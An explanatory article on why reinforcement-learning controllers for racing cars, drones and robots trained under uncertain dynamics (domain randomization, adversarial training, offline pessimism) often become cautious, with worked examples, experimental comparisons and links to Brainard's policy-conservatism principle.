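# Cautious controllers as a by-product of training under uncertain dynamics

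## Training a controller when its dynamics are uncertain

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a controller improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Engineers use it to train controllers for racing cars, drones and walking robots, usually in a physics simulator, where crashes do no damage. Because no simulator matches the real machine exactly, they often vary the simulated physics during training or expose the controller to artificial disturbances. Where no good simulator exists, they may train from a fixed log of past behaviour instead. Controllers trained in these ways often drive slower, keep wider margins or stay close to familiar actions, although nothing in the score favours restraint. This pattern, called *caution*, gives up some performance under the best estimate of the physics in exchange for a larger margin from failure.

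### A small car on a track

A small electric car drives itself round an indoor track. Twenty times a second, a computer reads the car's *state* (its position, heading and speed) and sends an *action* (a steering angle and a throttle setting). The *dynamics* are the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action. They depend on the car's mass, tyre grip, motor strength and any delay between a command and its effect. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the computer receives into an action. After each step the car receives a *reward*, here its progress along the track in metres during that step.

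One run of the car is an *episode*. It ends when the car leaves the track. Training searches for the policy with the highest *return*, the expected sum of rewards over the episode:

$$J(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $P$ the dynamics and $r_t$ the reward at step $t$. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number just below 1, shrinks later rewards and keeps the sum finite. With $\gamma=0.99$, a metre gained five seconds from now counts about as much as 0.37 metres gained now. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines the return in the same way, as a function of both the policy and the dynamics.

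Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, treat the end of an episode as a state that the system never leaves and that gives zero reward. At 2 metres per second, the car gains 0.1 metres per step, so its return is 0.1/(1 − 0.99), or 10, if it never leaves the track. If it leaves after 50 steps, its return is about 3.95. The reward has no term for leaving the track, but the car still loses about 6 of its 10 points because it makes no further progress.

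The same arithmetic determines how much risk is worth taking. Suppose the car could drive at 2.5 metres per second, with some constant chance of sliding off at each step. The faster policy has the higher return as long as that chance stays below about 0.25 per cent per step, or roughly one exit in every 20 seconds of driving. Rewarding only progress therefore already penalises crashing, even in a single, perfectly known simulator.

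### The sim-to-real gap

Suppose the simulator uses a fixed tyre friction coefficient of 0.8 and the track has a bend with a radius of 1 metre. The simulated car can hold that bend at up to about 2.8 metres per second. A policy that maximizes return will drive close to this limit, since the simulated car never slides unexpectedly. If the real floor is dusty and the coefficient is 0.7, the tightest arc the real car can hold at that speed has a radius of about 1.14 metres. The car runs wide and may leave the track, even though the policy performs excellently in simulation.

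Engineers call the mismatch between simulator and machine the *sim-to-real gap* or reality gap. The *nominal dynamics* are the simulator's best estimate of the machine, here the friction coefficient of 0.8 and everything else at its measured value. Friction is one of many sources of error. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), lists motors that respond with a lag, links that bend, communication delays, and batteries, whose voltage drops under load and reduces motor torque. Simulators rarely model batteries at all. The survey also describes how a policy can reach a high return in simulation by exploiting the simulator's errors, with manoeuvres that work only because the simulated physics is wrong.

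Researchers measure the shortfall of a policy trained in simulation in two ways. Aljalbout and colleagues define the *performance gap* as the difference between a policy's return in simulation and its return on the real machine. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) instead compares the policy's real return with that of the best possible policy for the real machine. A cautious policy can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. A car that drives slowly round both the simulated track and the real one has almost no performance gap, but it falls far short of what the real car could do.

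In an early experiment, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained policies in simulation to push a puck to a target, then ran them on a physical robot arm without further training. A policy trained in one fixed simulator failed in all 10 of its real trials. A policy with a memory of recent events, trained while 95 physical parameters varied, succeeded in 89 per cent of 28 trials. Memory accounts for part of that difference, since a policy with the same varied training but no memory succeeded in 67 per cent of 12 trials. The trial counts are small, but the gap between 0 and 67 per cent is too large to put down to luck.

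Peng and colleagues also tested which variations mattered by holding one parameter at a time fixed in training and running each resulting policy on the arm. Success fell from 89 to 29 per cent without variation in the time between actions, which stood in for control delay, and to 25 per cent without simulated sensor noise. Fixing the mass of the arm's links did less harm, lowering success to 64 per cent.

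### Three kinds of uncertainty

How a policy can handle a mismatch depends on the source of the uncertainty. Some randomness is new at every step, such as a draught across the track, noise in the speed sensor, or a command that arrives a few milliseconds late. One draught doesn't help predict the next, so the policy can only keep a safety margin. This is usually called *aleatoric* uncertainty, and *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) describes it as uncertainty that gathering more data does not reduce.

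Tyre grip is different. It stays constant for the whole run, but no sensor measures it. Fickinger and colleagues use a *latent Markov decision process*, in which the simulator draws such parameters at the start of each episode and hides them from the policy. An *adaptive policy*, which has access to recent history, can still infer them. If the car slides wide in the first bend, the policy can use this evidence about grip to brake earlier or later from then on. A *memoryless policy* cannot do this because it has only the current observation.

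An example from Grand-Clément shows the difference between drawing uncertain dynamics at every visit to a state and drawing them once per episode. A system repeatedly returns to a starting state, where the controller picks one of two actions. One action leads to a good state, worth 1 point, with probability $p$ and otherwise to a bad state, worth 0. The other action has the two probabilities swapped. Suppose a coin toss sets $p$ to 0 or 1. If the coin is tossed at every visit, no policy can reach the good state more than half the time on average. If it is tossed once per episode, a memoryless policy still averages one half, but a policy with memory can learn from its first try which action works and collect the point at every later visit.

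In practice, training mixes uncertainty that changes at every step with uncertainty that is fixed for an episode, sometimes in the same quantity. Peng and colleagues drew masses and joint damping once per episode. They drew the delay between actions at every step, but from a distribution whose rate they fixed for the episode. A policy with memory could therefore infer whether the system was slow or fast, but it could not know the next delay in advance.

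Limited data cause another kind of uncertainty. Suppose the only record of the car is a log from a careful human driver who never took the tight bend above 2 metres per second. The log doesn't show how the car responds at 2.8 metres per second, but a few more laps at that speed would. Uncertainty that further observation could remove is called *epistemic*. The standard division has only two classes, and hidden grip also counts as epistemic. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023), for instance, uses an unknown mass as an example of epistemic uncertainty. The two cases are still very different for a controller, because it can estimate the grip while driving, whereas a method that learns only from the log gets no further laps.

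### Three training objectives

Three families of methods correspond roughly to these situations. Each replaces the return under one known set of dynamics with a different quantity but keeps the same reward, metres of progress.

*Domain randomization* draws the simulator's parameters afresh, usually for each episode, and maximizes the average return over the draws:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\nu}\big[J(\pi,P_\xi)\big]$$

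Here $\xi$ stands for the drawn parameters, such as grip and mass, and $\nu$ for the distribution from which the simulator draws them. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes domain randomization as the dominant remedy for the sim-to-real gap; the hope is that the real machine falls within the training distribution. The designer chooses the *randomization range*, which is how widely the parameters vary around their nominal values. Peng and colleagues let the mass of each link vary from a quarter to four times its default, and joint damping from a fifth to twenty times its default. Other projects stay within 10 per cent of the nominal values. Because the objective is an average over draws, a disastrous draw counts only in proportion to its probability, and a policy may do badly on rare draws if it gains enough on common ones.

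*Worst-case training* gives up the distribution. The designer specifies a set $U$ of allowed dynamics, and training maximizes the return under the least favourable member of that set:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{P\in U}\; J(\pi,P)$$

The idea comes from robust control, a branch of engineering that developed from the late 1970s and designs controllers that tolerate errors in their models. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) applied it to neural-network policies by treating modelling errors as extra forces on the machine. A second policy, the *adversary*, applies destabilizing forces and receives the negative of the controller's reward. The controller trains against a frozen adversary, then the adversary trains against a frozen controller, and the cycle repeats. The amount of force available to the adversary determines how bad the worst case can be.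 With no force, the method reduces to ordinary training, and with too much, the adversary can prevent the controller from doing the task at all.

A worst case can mean either that the dynamics take their least favourable value once and keep it, or that they may change at every step. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) traces this distinction to Garud Iyengar. He showed that the best achievable return is the same either way when the dynamics of each state and action can vary independently of all the others. A car's grip does not meet that condition, because the same tyres affect it on every bend.

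In Grand-Clément's two-action example, two policies can have the same average return but different worst cases. When $p$ is 0 or 1 for the whole episode, a memoryless policy that always chooses the same action earns the full return in one world and nothing in the other, while one that chooses at random earns half in both. Domain randomization therefore ranks the two policies equally, since their averages over the two worlds are the same, while worst-case training favors the random one.

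*Offline reinforcement learning* is the family for thin data. It learns a policy from a fixed log and tries no new actions. Jiang and Xie explain the need for it with patients, students and users of online services, for whom no accurate simulator exists and on whom free experiment could do harm. The danger lies in the gaps of the log. A value estimate for taking the bend at 2.8 metres per second is a guess, and a search for the highest value will tend to pick out the guesses that err on the high side. The remedy is *pessimism*: training maximizes a deliberately low estimate of the return, $\hat J(\pi)$, built from the log so that it does not exceed the true return of any policy:

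$$\max_{\pi}\; \hat J(\pi),\qquad \hat J(\pi)\le J(\pi,P_{\text{real}})\ \text{ for all }\pi$$

The objective has this form in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using $\ell_p$ Confidence Sets* (2022). One common way to build the low estimate, set out in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is to subtract from the value of each state and action an amount that grows as the log contains less data on that pair. A learner that can still experiment instead raises the value of unfamiliar actions, so that it tries them and collects the missing data. For offline learning, *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends lowering poorly supported estimates as a way of acting cautiously. This pessimism penalizes unfamiliar actions, though, and if the human driver in the log was reckless, the familiar actions are the fast ones.

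### The same reward, different behaviour

All three objectives still reward the car only for metres of progress, but its driving can change, and the formula for the return partly explains why. The reward ranks outcomes, and the dynamics determine which outcomes a policy produces. Changing the dynamics used for training, or how the objective combines several sets of dynamics, can therefore change the ranking of policies even when the reward stays the same.

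Lee (2026) warns in the lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that a policy trained across widely different dynamics may prefer actions that are safe over the whole range, and so behave conservatively "even on the nominal robot". Lee offers this as practical advice, without an experiment.

A small experiment in *GzDRL* (2026) also suggests this effect, though its results are hard to interpret. It compared two policies trained to balance an inverted pendulum on a flying quadrotor. One trained with fixed parameters, and the other with mass, inertia and motor response varied by up to 10 per cent either way and redrawn every ten episodes. The policy trained with variation scored lower during training, about 398 against 428, but higher over 1,000 test episodes with randomized parameters, about 643 against 440. The paper describes its learning as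 more conservative. But the two training scores were measured under different conditions, and the difference of 30 is small compared with standard deviations of about 130. A lower score also doesn't show whether the quadrotor flew more gently or just less well.

The racing car raises the same difficulty. Suppose that after domain randomization it takes the bend at 2.4 metres per second instead of 2.8. That may be the best speed for a car that cannot sense how much grip it has. Or the varied simulator may have made the problem harder to learn, a risk that Lee also notes, and the policy may have missed a faster line that would have been just as safe. More training could help in the second case, but in the first the car would stay at the slower speed unless the policy gained some way to sense the grip.

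## What counts as caution and as an explicit penalty

A cautious controller gives up nominal return to gain margin, so lower speed alone does not show that the racing car has become cautious. Researchers have to measure both the lost return and the added margin.

### Measuring the trade

Lap time, average speed or return under the nominal dynamics shows the loss. The margin is harder to measure. Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025), in *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, raced a one-eighth-scale electric car round a 17-metre indoor track and recorded how far, and for how long, it strayed over the edge:

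$$E_{\text{off}}=\frac{1}{N}\int_0^T e_{\text{off}}(t)\,dt$$

Here $e_{\text{off}}(t)$ is the car's distance outside the track at time $t$ (zero whenever it is inside), $T$ is the length of the test and $N$ is the number of laps. A car that strays 2 centimetres over the edge for a tenth of a second in each lap scores 0.002 metre-seconds. The measure registers only mistakes that have already happened, so a car scores zero whether it stays 1 centimetre or 30 centimetres inside the edge.

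Measuring a failure rate takes many trials. Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, trained policies to fly small racing drones through gates and ran each for 1,000 simulated flights. With only 20 flights, a policy that crashes 2 per cent of the time would have no crashes about two times in three.

Distance to a boundary is informative only when compared with a baseline. In simulation, the fastest laps by Ferede and colleagues' policies took 1.6 seconds, against a theoretical optimum of 1.07 seconds. The researchers attribute most of the gap to the policies flying well away from the gate edges. When they forced the theoretical solution through the gate centres, it took 1.53 seconds. Their reward counts progress towards the centre of the next gate, which may be why the drones aim there. If so, the wide margin would come from the reward, whatever physics was used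 in training. Small steering movements are ambiguous too, since they can reflect restraint or a smooth, fast line.

### Robustness, risk aversion, pessimism and lack of skill

A *robust* policy keeps its performance when the dynamics change, and driving slower is only one way to achieve that. Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, trained a riderless bicycle in simulation with and without domain randomization and sensor noise, then compared the policies with all variation switched off. Averaged over five levels of difficulty, the randomized policy rode at about 2.7 metres per second and 89 per cent of its simulated robots survived, compared with 2.6 metres per second and 94 per cent for the unrandomized policy. The comparison rests on one training run per policy, and the speed difference disappears at the two hardest levels, but the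 randomized policy was, if anything, less cautious. On the physical robot, policies without randomization fell at once amid strong vibrations, while the team's randomized policy rode sections of a real mountain-bike trail.

*Risk aversion* is a preference about the spread of returns. In the racing example, the safe car at 2 metres per second and the faster one that sometimes slides off both average about 10 points at the break-even risk, so an objective that looks only at the average is indifferent between them. A common risk-averse objective is the *conditional value at risk*, the average return over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes:

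$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\mathbb{E}\big[Z \mid Z<\text{VaR}_\alpha(Z)\big]$$

$Z$ is the return, and $\text{VaR}_\alpha(Z)$ is the value below which the worst share $\alpha$ of returns falls. In the worst tenth of episodes, the slower car still scores 10, while the faster one scores about 2.3 because its worst episodes end within roughly two seconds.

A risk-averse method can still produce fast driving. In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) trained a tenth-scale off-road car in the real world with this objective. They also limited the car to small actions at first and widened the limits as its value estimates became more certain. They report speeds more than 10 per cent higher at the end of training, with fewer than half the failures along the way. Because the method combines several components, these gains can't be credited to the risk measure alone.

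*Pessimism* lowers the estimated value of actions. It affects behaviour only when it lowers some estimates more than others, because subtracting 3 points from all of them leaves the ranking unchanged. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) starts with a simple agent that watches a mentor and takes only actions it has seen the mentor take in the same state. This agent is conservative only in the sense that it follows precedent, so if it learned from a reckless driver's log, it could drive recklessly.

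In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) make the related point that whether robustness to limited knowledge produces caution depends on what the learner is uncertain about. They trained a system on images of handwritten digits. Naming the digit correctly earned 1 point, a wrong answer earned nothing, and a "help" action always earned 0.25. They then showed it pictures of clothes. A policy that followed a single neural network's reward estimates asked for help less than 2 per cent of the time. A policy that allowed for the worst of 20 networks, when it faced one picture at a time, asked for help 89 per cent of the time. The networks' estimates differed for the digit actions but agreed on 0.25 for help, which made help the safe choice. If the estimates had differed for help instead, the same method would have avoided it. The experiment varied beliefs about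 reward, and the paper leaves uncertainty about dynamics for further work.

Finally, a controller can be slow because it is bad at the task, without being any safer. Ferede and colleagues' 5-inch drone policy trained without randomization was the fastest of its group in simulation. In real flight it averaged about 7.3 metres per second, against 8.7 for the policy trained with 10 per cent randomization, and passed 8 to 13 gates instead of 46 or 47. Part of the speed difference may be due to starting from a hover, which takes up more of a short flight.

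### Degrees of explicit penalty

The claim that caution appears "without explicit penalties" can mean several things, because a training objective can discourage risk more or less directly.

The most direct way to make a controller cautious is to include a reward term for the behaviour itself. The reward in *Dynamic Lookahead Distance via Reinforcement Learning-Based Pure Pursuit for Autonomous Racing* (2026) falls when the controller abruptly changes how far ahead it aims or when the upcoming path is sharply curved. It also falls when the car stalls, which discourages excessive slowness. Ferede and colleagues subtract a small amount from the reward in proportion to the drone's rate of rotation. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), researchers adjusted the weights on collisions and overtaking to make racing agents in the video game Gran Turismo 7 more aggressive or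 more timid. When the reward includes such a term, gentle driving may be what the designer asked for.

A *crash cost* penalizes a single event rather than the style of driving. It is common in racing. Czechmanowski and colleagues subtract 1 when the car leaves the track. The reward in *FAST* (2025) also subtracts 1 for a crash or an exit, and Ferede and colleagues subtract 10 for a collision. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) lists penalties for leaving the course, hitting a wall and hitting other cars in the reward of GT Sophy, an established agent for the game.

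The explicit penalty can be small compared with the implicit one. Czechmanowski and colleagues reward progress in metres, so their penalty of 1 for leaving the track equals about a third of a second of driving. Leaving the track also resets the car to a random position. If training treats that reset as the end of an episode, the car loses the reward for all its later progress, which is about 15 points at its average speed and with their discount factor of 0.99.

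With *termination alone*, the only penalty for a crash is the lost future reward. Sivashangaran, Khairnar and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing*, reward the square of the throttle setting and end the episode at a collision, with no further penalty. They argue that explicit collision penalties make a car drive timidly and avoid walls excessively. They estimate the implicit penalty for a crash at about $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 steps of full-throttle reward with their discount factor. Sivashangaran and colleagues also used termination alone in a later paper on collision avoidance.

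Sivashangaran and colleagues' argument about timidity is hard to reconcile with the size of the penalty in their comparison. A collision subtracts 1 point, while full throttle earns 5 points at every step and the future reward lost in a crash can reach 500. A penalty this small should hardly change which policy is best. If it did make the car timid, it more likely did so by affecting the learning process, and they do blame the variance that such penalties introduce. Their reward also penalises behaviour directly, subtracting 2 whenever the steering swings from one extreme to the other in a single step.

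Jenelten and colleagues compared ending the episode when the bicycle leaves the trail with giving a small bonus for every step it stays on. The bonus is in effect a crash penalty, because a robot that falls stops receiving it. The policy trained with termination was slower, averaging 2.58 metres per second against 2.73, but no safer. It survived less often, 70 against 78 per cent at the hardest level, and spent about as much time off the trail.

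Some rewards have no crash term. The default time-trial reward for Gran Turismo 7 in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, for example, counts only progress along the course. If a collision also doesn't end the episode, hitting a wall can increase the agent's reward. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) includes a barrier penalty to stop the agent from using the barriers to change direction quickly.

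A *risk measure in the objective*, such as the one Stachowicz and Levine use, leaves the reward unchanged but makes the objective averse to bad outcomes. Some offline methods go further and explicitly penalize uncertainty. In conservative Q-learning, as Stachowicz and Levine describe it, training leaves the reward unchanged but lowers the estimated value of randomly sampled actions that the data do not cover. Domain randomization and worst-case training add no such term, though the worst-case objective is averse to bad dynamics by construction.

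Most racing rewards penalise crashing, and even when they don't, ending an episode early loses future reward. The controller therefore has a reason to avoid failure even without uncertain dynamics. The defensible claim is only that, with the reward fixed, behaviour changes when the training dynamics become uncertain.

### A slower, safer car without added uncertainty

One result from Czechmanowski and colleagues shows how easily other causes can look like this effect. A real steering motor takes time to turn the wheels, and the drive motor takes time to change their speed. The simulator represented each delay as a lag. For steering, the equation was:

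$$\dot\delta(t)=\frac{1}{T_\delta}\big(\delta_{\text{ref}}(t)-\delta(t)\big)$$

The actual angle $\delta$ approaches the commanded angle $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ at a rate set by the time constant $T_\delta$. The team also trained a policy in a simulator without these lags. They ran both policies on the real car for 20 laps and compared them with an expert human driver and with *model predictive control*, which repeatedly plans a few seconds ahead using a model of the car.

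| Driver | Average lap (s) | Fastest lap inside the track (s) | Off-track error (m·s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained with actuator lag | 5.768 | 5.561 | 0.00216 |
| Policy trained without actuator lag | 6.785 | 6.430 | 0.00118 |
| Model predictive control | 5.804 | 5.639 | 0.00083 |
| Expert human | 5.939 | 5.847 | 0.01970 |

The policy trained without lag was 18 per cent slower than the one trained with lag and strayed off the track about half as much. Both results make it look cautious, but its training contained no extra uncertainty. It had learned to drive a car that responds instantly, so it steered late on the real one. The policy trained with lag began steering earlier to compensate. The slower car probably had spare grip, which could explain why it strayed less.

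The difference in off-track error is also tiny, equivalent to being 1 centimetre off the track for a tenth of a second per lap. The loss of speed is much larger, but it occurred on the real car, which differs from the simulator the policy trained in. Running the policy in that simulator would help explain the loss. If the policy laps quickly there, its slowness on the real car comes from the simulator's inaccuracy rather than a learned preference for margin.

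### A test that isolates the effect

To show that uncertainty caused the caution, an experiment has to hold the reward, the nominal dynamics and the training budget constant and vary only the distribution of dynamics in training. It then has to measure every policy's speed and failures under the same nominal dynamics. The actuator comparison doesn't meet these conditions because its two policies had different nominal dynamics.

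The policy's inputs and actions must stay the same too. In simulation, Czechmanowski and colleagues found that a policy that directly set wheel speed performed as well as one that set the rate at which wheel speed changed. On the real car, the policy that directly set wheel speed often overshot the track edge by more than 20 centimetres and could not complete 10 laps without crashing.

Ferede and colleagues come close to this design. For each drone, they used the same reward, network and budget of 100 million steps while randomizing the measured parameters by 0, 10, 20 or 30 per cent. Czechmanowski and colleagues did much the same with the car. As they varied friction more widely, its laps became slower and its off-track error smaller. Lee recommends testing such policies on the nominal system and on held-out parameter values, sensor conditions and delays. Those tests can distinguish a policy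 that gives up speed for robustness from one that is worse everywhere.

An equal training budget also does not guarantee equal learning. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) describes a simulated two-legged runner trained with domain randomization, with the true mass and friction given to the policy as inputs. With one choice of how to vary the parameters, this policy did worse than one trained against an adversary, even on the settings used to train the randomized policy. The paper attributes this partly to optimization difficulties. Experimenters therefore need several training runs, and longer ones, before they interpret a drop in nominal speed as caution.

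Comparisons also need more than two randomization ranges. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025) compared three on a humanoid robot. The error in following a commanded forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with the narrow range, 0.20 with the middle one and 0.27 with the wide one. Wide randomization therefore improved tracking relative to the narrow range but worsened it relative to the middle one, so its apparent effect depends on the baseline. This error is not a measure of caution, because it does not show whether the robot walked too slowly or too fast.

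## When the best average policy is a cautious one

In problems small enough to solve by hand, a formula gives the best policy without training. If that policy is slow, the slowness is the best response to uncertain dynamics and not a failure of training. This section works through two such problems, which are illustrations and do not model a real machine. In one, a car crashes if it exceeds a speed limit that the driver cannot see. In the other, nothing crashes, and the penalty rises smoothly with error and effort.

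### A speed limit the driver cannot see

A driver takes a single bend at a speed $v$. The tyres hold up to a top safe speed $L$. The driver earns $v$ if $v$ is no higher than $L$, and nothing otherwise, so the reward itself favours fast driving. The nominal value of $L$ is 10, in arbitrary units, but the simulator draws it uniformly from $10-w$ to $10+w$, where $w$ is the randomization range, and the driver does not observe it. With $w=2$, the top safe speed can vary by 20 per cent either way. On the 1-metre bend with a nominal friction coefficient of 0.8, that corresponds to coefficients from about 0.51 to 1.15, because the top safe speed grows with the square root of friction.

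Any speed up to $10-w$ is safe on every draw and earns $v$. At a higher speed, the chance that the tyres hold is $(10+w-v)/2w$, so the average reward is

$$R(v)=v\cdot\frac{10+w-v}{2w}\qquad\text{for } 10-w\le v\le 10+w$$

This curve peaks at $v=(10+w)/2$. If the peak lies below $10-w$, the driver does best at $10-w$ itself, the highest speed that never fails. The best speed is therefore the larger of the two:

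$$v^*=\max\left(10-w,\ \frac{10+w}{2}\right)$$

Suppose the driver is at $10-w$ and considers going 0.1 faster. That gains 0.1 on nearly every draw, but it loses the whole reward on the few draws where the limit falls within the extra 0.1. With $w=2$, those draws make up 2.5 per cent and lose 8 points each, an average loss of 0.2, so the driver should stay at $10-w$. With $w=4$, they make up 1.25 per cent and lose 6 points each, an average loss of 0.075, so going faster raises the average reward. The switch comes at $w=10/3$, where the gain and the loss are equal.

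| $w$ | Best speed | Chance of a crash | Average reward | Best speed if a crash costs 10 | Chance of a crash at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 12.5% | 6.13 | 6 | 0 |
| 8 | 9 | 43.75% | 5.06 | 4 | 12.5% |

Without a crash cost, the best speed falls from 10 to 8 and then 7 as the range widens, but at $w=8$ it rises again to 9. By then the only speed that is safe on every draw is 2. So little reward is left at the safe end that the driver does better to gamble, and crashes almost half the time. (Worst-case training would choose $10-w$ in every row, which at $w=8$ means a speed of 2.)

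A driver who ignored the uncertainty and always drove at 10 would average 5 points at any range above zero. Slowing down raises the average to 8 points at $w=2$ but only to 5.06 at $w=8$, where the choice of speed hardly matters.

A test under the nominal dynamics would not reveal the gambling. When the limit is exactly 10, speeds of 8, 7 and 9 are all safe and slower than necessary, so the driver appears cautious at every range. At $w=8$ the apparent loss of speed is only 10 per cent. The crashes show up only in tests that draw the limit from the whole range.

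The driver slows down because driving 1 unit too slowly loses only 1 point, while driving slightly too fast loses everything. If the reward instead fell by the same amount for each unit above or below the limit, the best speed would be 10 however wide the range. The imbalance can also favor driving faster. Suppose the car has to jump a gap, clears it only if its speed is at least $L$, and earns $20-v$ if it does. With $w=2$, the best speed is then 12. Uncertainty still moves the driver away from failure, but the driver now fails by going too slowly.

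### Crash costs that matter only under uncertainty

The last two columns of the table add a penalty of 10 for crashing. This moves the peak of the average reward from $(10+w)/2$ to $w/2$, so the best speed is the larger of $10-w$ and $w/2$. A driver who knows the limit still takes the bend at 10 and never crashes, and would do the same if the penalty were 1,000. The penalty also changes nothing at $w=2$, because the driver already avoids every crash. At $w=8$ it lowers the best speed from 9 to 4 and the chance of a crash from 43.75 to 12.5 per cent.

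Crash penalties in racing rewards could work in the same way. In an exact simulator, a good policy may never crash, so the penalty doesn't affect its speed. Once the simulator varies grip, the fastest lines sometimes fail, and the same penalty starts to favor slower driving. An experimenter who widens the randomization range without changing the reward could rightly attribute the slowdown to the range, but it would also depend partly on the crash penalty.

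Lost future reward can play the part of the crash cost. Suppose that one bend follows another without end, that a crash ends the episode with no further penalty, and that each later bend counts 0.99 times as much as the one before. Let $p$ be the chance that the tyres hold at speed $v$. If the simulator draws a fresh limit at every bend, a driver who keeps to one speed has the return

$$V=p\,(v+0.99\,V)=\frac{p\,v}{1-0.99\,p}$$

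At $w=8$, the best speed is now 2. It earns a return of 200, while a speed of 9 earns only about 11, because the car soon meets a bend it can't hold. If the simulator instead draws the limit once and keeps it for the whole episode, a car that survives the first bend survives them all. The return is then $p\,v/(1-0.99)$, which is highest at the same speed as for a single bend, 9. (A driver who could learn the limit along the way would do better.)

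The two simulators have the same reward and parameter range, but the best fixed speed is 2 in one and 9 in the other. How often the simulator redraws its parameters can therefore matter as much as how widely it varies them. Peng and colleagues mixed the two redraw schedules in their robot-arm training.

### Uncertain control and uncertain drift

A crash is an abrupt failure. Many control problems have no such edge, and the effect of uncertainty is then weaker and can go in either direction. Let $x$ be a car's distance from the line it should follow and $u$ the correction it applies. The next distance is

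$$x'=a\,x+b\,u$$

The drift $a$ is how much of the present error carries over to the next step, and $b$ is the effect of the action. The simulator redraws $a$ and $b$ independently at every step, both with mean 1 and with variances $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$. Each step has cost $x^2+u^2$, which penalizes both error and effort, and the controller minimizes the total expected cost over all future steps.

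The best controller in a problem of this kind applies a correction proportional to the error, $u=-Kx$. The factor $K$ is its *gain*. To find it, write the total cost from error $x$ onwards as $Px^2$, where $P$ is a number still to be determined. This total equals the cost of the present step plus the expected cost from the next state onwards:

$$P x^2=\min_u\Big\{x^2+u^2+P\big[(x+u)^2+\sigma_a^2x^2+\sigma_b^2u^2\big]\Big\}$$

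The expression in square brackets is the expected value of $x'^2$. It consists of the square of the average next error plus the variance that the random drift and the random effect of the action add. Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives the gain, and putting that gain back into the equation gives a second relation between $K$ and $P$:

$$K=\frac{P}{1+P(1+\sigma_b^2)},\qquad \frac{1}{P}=K-\sigma_a^2$$

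Eliminating $P$ leaves a quadratic equation for the gain alone:

$$K^2+(1+\sigma_b^2-\sigma_a^2)\,K=1$$

With no uncertainty, the gain is 0.62. A variance of 0.2 in $b$ lowers it to about 0.57, and the same variance in $a$ raises it to about 0.68. Starting from an error of 10, the three controllers leave average errors of 3.8, 4.3 and 3.2, respectively, after one step.

The terms in the cost equation explain the difference in direction. If the effect of the action is random, a larger action adds more randomness, through the term $\sigma_b^2u^2$, so a smaller action is better. If the drift is random, the randomness grows with the error, through $\sigma_a^2x^2$. The present action cannot change the current error, but it affects the next one and hence how much randomness the drift adds after that. The cost factor $P$ rises from 1.62 to 2.10, which justifies a larger action now. A controller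 with only one step left would ignore uncertain drift altogether.

In this model, only the difference between the two variances enters the equation. If they are equal, the gain is the same as under certainty, as long as they are not so large (above about 0.62) that no controller can keep the total cost finite. Randomizing drift and control effect by the same amount therefore produces no caution in the best controller.

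The effect is also small. Under nominal dynamics, the cost with a gain of 0.57 is about 0.5 per cent higher than with the best gain, and when $b$ varies it is about 0.6 per cent lower. In the hidden-limit example, the driver at $w=2$ gives up 20 per cent of the nominal reward. The standard deviation of $b$ is 45 per cent of its mean, compared with about 12 per cent for the speed limit, so an abrupt failure produces far more caution than a smooth cost, even with much less uncertainty.

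### Brainard's principle and its exceptions

Economists studied this problem for governments and central banks long before engineers randomized simulators. The starting point is Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, who considered how uncertainty about the response to a policy should change the choice of policy. A central bank, for instance, wants to offset a shock $x$ to inflation by moving its interest rate by $r$. On average, each unit of $r$ removes $k$ units of inflation, but the true effect varies around $k$ with variance $\sigma_k^2$. The bank minimizes the expected square of the inflation that remains. Barlevy (2009), in *Policymaking under uncertainty*, derives the solution:

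$$r=\frac{x}{k+\sigma_k^2/k}$$

With $k=1$ and no uncertainty, the bank offsets the whole shock. When $k$ has a variance of 0.2, the bank offsets 83 per cent and accepts missing its target on average, because a larger move would make the outcome more variable. Random inflation that doesn't depend on the bank's actions leaves the response unchanged. The economist Alan Blinder later named the result the "Brainard Conservatism Principle", as *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (2023) recounts.

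Conservatism in this literature means reacting weakly to new information. For a car, that means correcting gently, not keeping a wide margin. A car that corrects gently after a gust stays off its line for longer, and near the edge of the track that could be more dangerous than correcting sharply.

Barlevy notes that Brainard carefully limited his result to certain kinds of uncertainty, though others have cited it as a general rule. Shupp (1976), in *Uncertainty and Optimal Policy Intensity in Fiscal and Incomes Policies*, found an early exception in a model of government spending with the same form as the linear example above. The state is the gap between actual and target national income, and the action is extra spending. He reached the same three results: the best response is weaker when the effect of spending is uncertain, stronger when the carry-over of the income gap is uncertain, and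 unchanged by purely additive noise.

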